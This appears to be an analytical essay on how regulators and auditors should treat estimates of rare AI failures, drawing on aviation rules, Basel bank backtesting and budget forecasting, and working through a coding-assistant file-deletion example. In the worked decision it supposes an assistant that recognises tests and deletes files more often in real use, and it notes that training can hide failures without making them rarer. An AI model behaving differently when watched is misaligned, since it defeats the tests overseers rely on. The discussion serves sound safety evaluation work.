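Regulators rely on design rules where they can't trust a risk figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard whose writers left out methods for predicting reliability from the way a program was developed, because they had no confidence in the results. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopaedia article on the rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the main requirements. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Developers must also assign each function one of five levels, A to E, and check their work most strictly where an undiscovered design error would do the most harm. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) adds that one safeguard is seldom enough and recommends combining several,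 such as backup systems and isolation between components. The FAA replaced this circular with *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

Design rules also depend on assumptions. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a program that could push the nose down relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within seconds, so it rated one as less than catastrophic, and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic didn't apply. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

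The ban on single failures is easy to apply to AI. With the small program that stops the coding assistant from deleting unlisted files, a mistake by the model is no longer enough to cause the loss. Adding a second language model as a backup is less reassuring, since two models trained on similar text may well fail on the same inputs, as the 27 programs did. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if it has few interacting parts and simple interactions between them. A large neural network has a great many parts that interact in complex ways, so the rule is more useful for the software around the model than for the model itself.

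### Bank losses

Banks must hold capital to cover trading losses. Since 1996, rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for national regulators, have let banks calculate the amount with their own models. Each day, the model produces a "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The bank counts the exceptions, which are the days among the last 250 when its loss exceeded that day's value at risk. Its capital requirement is normally a multiple of its average value at risk, and too many exceptions raise the multiple.

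The table gives the 1996 multipliers. We calculated the probabilities by treating the days as independent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 4 | 0.025% | 3% |

Under the earlier Basel rule, a bank whose losses exceed its stated limit twice as often as they should avoids any penalty 44% of the time. A year of trading is too short to test a 1-in-100 event well, and it can't test a 1-in-10,000 event at all. The rule compensates by multiplying the bank's risk figure by 3 even when its record is perfect. Later Basel rules use a multiplier that starts at 1.5 and rises to 2, but they still count the days when losses exceed the limit over a 250-day period.

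The penalty changes what banks report. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. An accurate model would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were only two. Overstating risk ties up some of a bank's capital, but too many exceptions tie up capital and also damage its reputation. The count also doesn't reflect the size of a loss, so a loss ten times the limit counts the same as one slightly above it.

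A developer who predicts the rates of common failures before release could keep a similar score by counting how often the rates observed in use fall outside the predicted ranges. Regulators could use the score without understanding how the ranges were produced, which would help when estimates are based on explanations too long for anyone to read. But failures would be harder to count than the losses a bank learns of every evening, because a user may never notice that a chatbot's answer was wrong. Developers also replace their models so often that a long record would mostly describe older ones. For catastrophes, a clean record of any feasible length would provide almost no evidence about the risk.

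### Budget forecasts

The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what proposed laws would cost, usually over ten years. In March 2010, it estimated that President Obama's health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion. The figure depended on how employers, insurers, patients and state governments would react to a complicated law, but the office gave no range.

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) criticises this practice. Analysts get an exact answer by adding assumptions that the evidence doesn't support, and readers who see only the answer can't tell how much it depends on them. He proposes that the office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill. If Congress needs a single number for its procedures, the office could choose one within the range by a fixed convention.

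Some officials publish forecasts as ranges, although the usual objection is that politicians won't accept them. Manski retells a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But in 1996, the Bank of England began to publish its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which bands of colour show how likely different outcomes are.

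Budget scores are harder to check than most forecasts, because nobody observes what the government would have spent without the law. Common AI failures are easier to check, since a developer can measure them after release. For rare failures, Manski's two estimates are easy to produce but very far apart. For the three conditions, they would be 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The convention for choosing a single number then matters as much as it did for the control rods, because the geometric mean is 10⁻¹² and the ordinary average is 500,000 times higher.

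## How should auditors and regulators treat such estimates?

The main AI rules and proposals of December 2026 give regulators no guidance on what to do when a risk estimate could be 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻⁶ depending on one assumption. They mostly cover who assesses a model and who may stop its release, and contain little about which methods may be used to estimate risk.

### What the rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text. It describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

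Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk from a model. They may give the estimate as numbers, as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". They then decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria they have written and justified themselves, and may release the model only if it is. The decision must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including how accurate similar past assessments were.

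The Code does not set different standards for sampled and deductive estimates. Its statistical advice is about model evaluations, where large samples and measures of statistical significance are among the suggested signs of quality. It mentions quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour only in a list of possible safety measures. A deductive estimate would come under the general rule on risk estimation, which requires state-of-the-art methods but no particular kind of error bar. A signatory could therefore report a risk of 10⁻¹⁸, and the main protection against a mistake would be the safety margin, whose size the Code does not specify.

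For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, signatories must also define risk tiers by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates to these tiers, but a low estimate can't replace the capability test.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump in September 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). These deadlines don't settle what evidence an auditor may accept. The companies have also set January dates for board reviews and for control standards, which could address that question (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to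 ‘monitor model safety’*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The comparison does not mention any bill treating sampled and reasoned figures differently. The regulator would still have to decide how to treat reasoned figures, at least for failures too rare to test.

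### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the argument for it deserves. They compare the claim to a weather forecast of sunshine, and the confidence to the forecaster's reliability, which is 95% if 19 out of 20 past forecasts of sunshine were right.

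A developer can often get more confidence by claiming less. Suppose the failure rate would be 10⁻⁴ if the argument for the claim were wrong. A claim of 10⁻⁸ with 60% confidence then gives an average risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A claim of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence gives a lower average risk, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, even though the claimed failure rate is 1,000 times higher.

Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven components, such as detecting the attack within one day and shutting the model down within another. Multiplying illustrative probabilities for the components gives a confidence of only 20%. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% for each component,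 or 99.95% if the case had 100 components.

Multiplying is valid only if the components are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby's other method doesn't need that assumption. It adds up the doubts, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, so both methods require nearly the same confidence in each component. Independence therefore matters far less here than it did for the catastrophe detector's three conditions.

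Finding a source for the 99.3% is harder. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking several language models to play the experts in a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They favour this because they consider it more reproducible than human judgement. But reproducible estimates can still share an error, as Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs did.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method based on risk assessments in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace each path from a model's abilities to a harm and estimate how likely each step is, given the steps before it. They then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion, rather than giving an exact probability. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons,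 they keep the highest well-justified estimate.

Bands prevent false precision, but choosing a band doesn't show how wrong the estimate could be. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ could belong several bands higher if the argument behind it has a 5% chance of failing. Keeping the highest estimate helps only if someone on the team has noticed the possible flaw.

### Accept only samples and proofs

A regulator could refuse any figure that isn't based on random sampling or proof. Butler and Finelli's conclusions about flight software support this caution. Wisakanto and colleagues call provable assurances the most dependable kind, but they also accept weaker evidence.

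The best argument for a strict rule is that auditors know what can go wrong with a sample, and a valid proof cannot leave out a relation that matters. But a deductive estimate can be badly wrong with nothing in the calculation showing the error, as happened with the cruder Sudoku estimates.

However, the rule gives a regulator little help with rare failures, because neither sampling nor current proofs can show that a large model's failure rate is below a very low limit. The regulator would have to block the model, choose a looser limit or rely on design rules, as aviation does. Sampled figures also depend on unproved assumptions, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. An estimate from the weights doesn't require testing the model.

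A regulator that refused all deductive figures would also ignore evidence that a risk is too high. If a developer's own analysis puts the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the regulator should want to know, even if nobody has sampled the failure. A more sensible rule would refuse these figures only as evidence that a risk is low enough.

### Accept deductive figures at a discount

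Auditors and regulators could also count a deductive estimate but assume that the risk is higher, as the Code's safety margin suggests. How they raise the estimate matters a great deal. The table compares multiplying it by 1,000 with using the formula from Ord and colleagues, assuming a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ if it is.

| Developer's estimate | Multiplied by 1,000 | With a 5% chance of a flaw |
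|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A developer can cancel out the multiplier by claiming a lower risk. With the formula, lowering the claim below about 10⁻⁷ makes almost no difference to the result. The developer can then improve the result only by giving the regulator reason to think that a flaw is less likely or less harmful, for example with a second argument of a different kind or a good record on other models.

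The main objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of a flaw is 5%. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems and warn against relying on their absolute values. A fixed 5% would also apply equally to careful and careless arguments.

A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by working backwards from the limit. If a flaw would raise the failure rate to 10⁻⁴ and the limit is 10⁻⁶, the chance of a flaw must be below 1%. The regulator then only has to judge whether the chance is below 1%, and can publish the reasons. For a limit of 10⁻¹², the chance would have to be below 1 in 100 million, which no one could credibly claim for a new method.

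### Use them to rank risks and direct tests

Auditors could use deductive estimates to decide what to test, without treating them as evidence that a model meets a limit. The reviewers of the 1975 reactor study wanted regulators to use its ranking of dangers in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues find that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case even when the resulting number is hard to defend.

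Estimates can rank models correctly even when their absolute values are wrong. If an estimator overlooks the same relation in two versions of a model, and both estimates are ten times too low, the version with the lower estimate is still the safer one. Analysing the weights may also suggest inputs that make failures more common, which auditors can use for importance sampling.

The ranking can still be wrong, because an overlooked relation may affect some risks much more than others, as with the pairs of primes that differ by 1 and by 2. If auditors never test the failures ranked lowest, they are in effect approving them based on the estimate alone.

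Auditors can reduce this danger by testing some low-ranked failures at random. Suppose there are 50 of these and auditors thoroughly test five. If ten of the 50 are far more common than estimated, the auditors have a 69% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is, the chance is 10%. For a catastrophe that nobody can test, ranking does not establish whether the model is safe enough to release.

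### A worked decision

Suppose a regulator allows a coding assistant to delete a file without permission in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks (10⁻⁴). The developer's deductive estimate is 10⁻⁸. An auditor draws 30,000 random tasks and finds no failures. The table shows four ways to report the risk.

| Basis | Figure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive estimate alone | 10⁻⁸ | The argument is sound |
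| Clean runs alone | At most 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence | The tests represent real use, the grading is correct and the assistant behaves normally in tests |
| Both, with 95% credence in the argument after the tests | About 5 × 10⁻⁶ on average | The 95% is right, and the rate is 10⁻⁴ if the argument is flawed |
| Both, with 95% credence in the argument before the tests | At most about 7 × 10⁻⁷ on average | The 95% is right, and the tests meet the conditions for clean runs |

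By the 3/n rule, the clean runs alone put the rate just below the limit. The third row is a mixture, 0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴. For the case where the argument is flawed, it uses the sampled limit as the rate by convention. The true rate could be lower or, with bad luck in the tests, higher.

The last row does not depend on a guess about the effect of a flaw. If the rate with a flaw is r, the chance of 30,000 clean runs is about e^(−30,000r). A large r would probably have shown up in the tests, and a small r adds little risk. The product r × e^(−30,000r) is largest when r is 1/30,000, where it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by the initial odds of a flaw, 5 to 95, gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. The 10⁻⁸ from the case where the argument is sound hardly changes this figure.

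All four figures meet the limit, so the regulator could approve the assistant on this point without trusting the deductive estimate. But the sampled result only just meets it. A single failure in the 30,000 runs would raise its upper bound to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, above the regulator's limit, and would also be strong evidence against the developer's argument. If a flaw in the argument means a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, and credence in the argument was 95% before the tests, one failure would reduce that credence to about 4%.

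With a limit of 10⁻⁶, the result would depend on the method. There would be about 100 times too few clean runs to show that the limit is met, the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would fail, and the estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ would pass. The two estimates differ because the first assumes that the 95% credence already reflects the clean runs, and the second assumes that it does not. Auditors should therefore write down their credence before they see the results, or they may count the same evidence twice.

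The type of error bar can also change the verdict. Suppose the rate has a 95% probability of being 10⁻⁸ and a 5% probability of being 10⁻⁴. A developer could truthfully report a 95% credible interval with an upper end of 10⁻⁸, because that interval can exclude the whole 5%, or a 99% interval, whose upper end has to be 10⁻⁴.

A deductive estimate can be most useful when the tests themselves are in doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant recognises tests and, in real use, deletes files in 1% of tasks. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ to the average risk, which is the regulator's entire original limit. A sound estimate from the weights would rule it out, so it adds to the risk only if the argument behind that estimate is also flawed. If the two problems are unrelated, the contribution falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶. But a model that behaves differently in tests may also have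 the kind of structure that the argument misses, and if the two problems always occur together, the contribution is 10⁻⁴ again.

The regulator could also approve the assistant for a small group of users first. Samwald and colleagues include gradual access, guided by monitoring after release, among their examples of safety measures. After 3 million real tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 10⁻⁶, provided that users report the deletions. This approach is reasonable when users can restore the deleted files from a backup, but not when even one failure would be unacceptable.

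### When the developer chooses the method

The calculations above assume that the developer's 10⁻⁸ is an honest best guess. But the developer wants a low figure and chooses the method and the arguments. As in the example of the digits of square roots, an estimate can be misleading when the arguments behind it are true but one-sided.

Choosing among methods has a similar effect. Suppose ten methods are equally good, their errors are independent, and each is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 35 times too low. Under the same assumptions, the highest of ten assessors' estimates would typically be about 35 times too high. This is a drawback of the rule that Wisakanto and colleagues use to prevent underestimates.

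Developers can report sampled results selectively, as they can with deductive estimates. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, a batch of 30,000 runs has a 5% chance of containing no failures, so a developer who runs 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch to report. An auditor can expose this by drawing a new sample. Rerunning a deductive calculation gives the same answer, so the auditor has to look for arguments that the developer left out.

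Barrett and colleagues expect the people who write a safety case to favour evidence for it, so they recommend appointing others to argue against the case. The writers look for weaknesses first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then outside reviewers. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution each argue one side. They cite a case in which outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

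For a deductive estimate, the challengers would look for overlooked relations inside the model that raise the estimated risk. They would need the weights, computing power and time. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but nobody knows how long it takes to find an important one in a large network. A regulator could require the developer to pay a reward for any valid argument that raises the estimate tenfold. An unclaimed reward would be some evidence for the estimate, and stronger evidence if many capable people had tried to claim it.

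Under the US accord, companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason not to look too hard for unfavourable arguments. The Code defines independent evaluators as having no financial dependence on the developer, and the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would also make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others. Liability gives developers a reason to avoid understating common risks, but a weaker one when the risk is a catastrophe whose costs exceed everything the company owns.

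A rule that rewards low estimates of failure gives developers a reason to train models until the estimate is low. As in ARC's plan, this training could make failures harder to detect without making them rarer. The auditor could guard against this by using a different estimator and keeping some of its arguments secret until training has finished.

### What a report should disclose

A regulator can judge a deductive figure only if the report includes enough information to recalculate it under other assumptions. The table gives possible entries for the coding assistant, with invented details where the worked decision has none.

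| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of tasks in which the assistant deletes a file without permission, for requests like those that professional programmers sent last month |
| Assumptions | The formula for the requests fits real ones. Relations among more than three neurons don't matter. If they do, the rate could be as high as 10⁻⁴ |
| Kind of error bar | No sampling error bar for the 10⁻⁸. The auditor put the chance of a flawed argument at 5% before the tests |
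| Record on known cases | On 60 other models with known failure rates, the method was within a factor of ten for 52. Its worst estimate was 400 times too low |
| Random checks | The auditor drew 30,000 tasks and found no failures, which gives an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence |
| Who chose the arguments | The developer chose 12 of the 40 arguments it tried. Adding the other 28 raises the estimate from 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

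The quantity being estimated needs a unit, such as per task or per year, as well as a distribution of inputs. At 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per task means about one deletion a day. Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood bands apply to a whole assessment period, so this risk would belong in the highest band if the period were a year.

Signatories of the Code already have to report some of this information, including their assumptions about how people will use the model, details of the safety margin, and foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. They must also supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. Five examples help a reader see what a test was like, but they are far too few to check a failure rate. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to record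 how much the result changes when a critical assumption changes, which may be more informative for a deductive estimate than any single error bar.

A developer's record of testing the method on known cases should include the failure rates of the models tested. If the record covers 60 models and all of them failed more than once in 10,000 tasks, it provides little evidence about estimates of 10⁻⁸. The record should also include every model on which the developer tried the method, because the developer could otherwise leave out the least accurate estimates.

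The arguments that the developer tried and left out are probably the hardest to obtain, because an auditor may have no way of knowing they exist. The Code requires signatories to track the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide evidence of them on request. A regulator could extend this to a dated log of every argument given to the estimator, with the estimate before and after each one.
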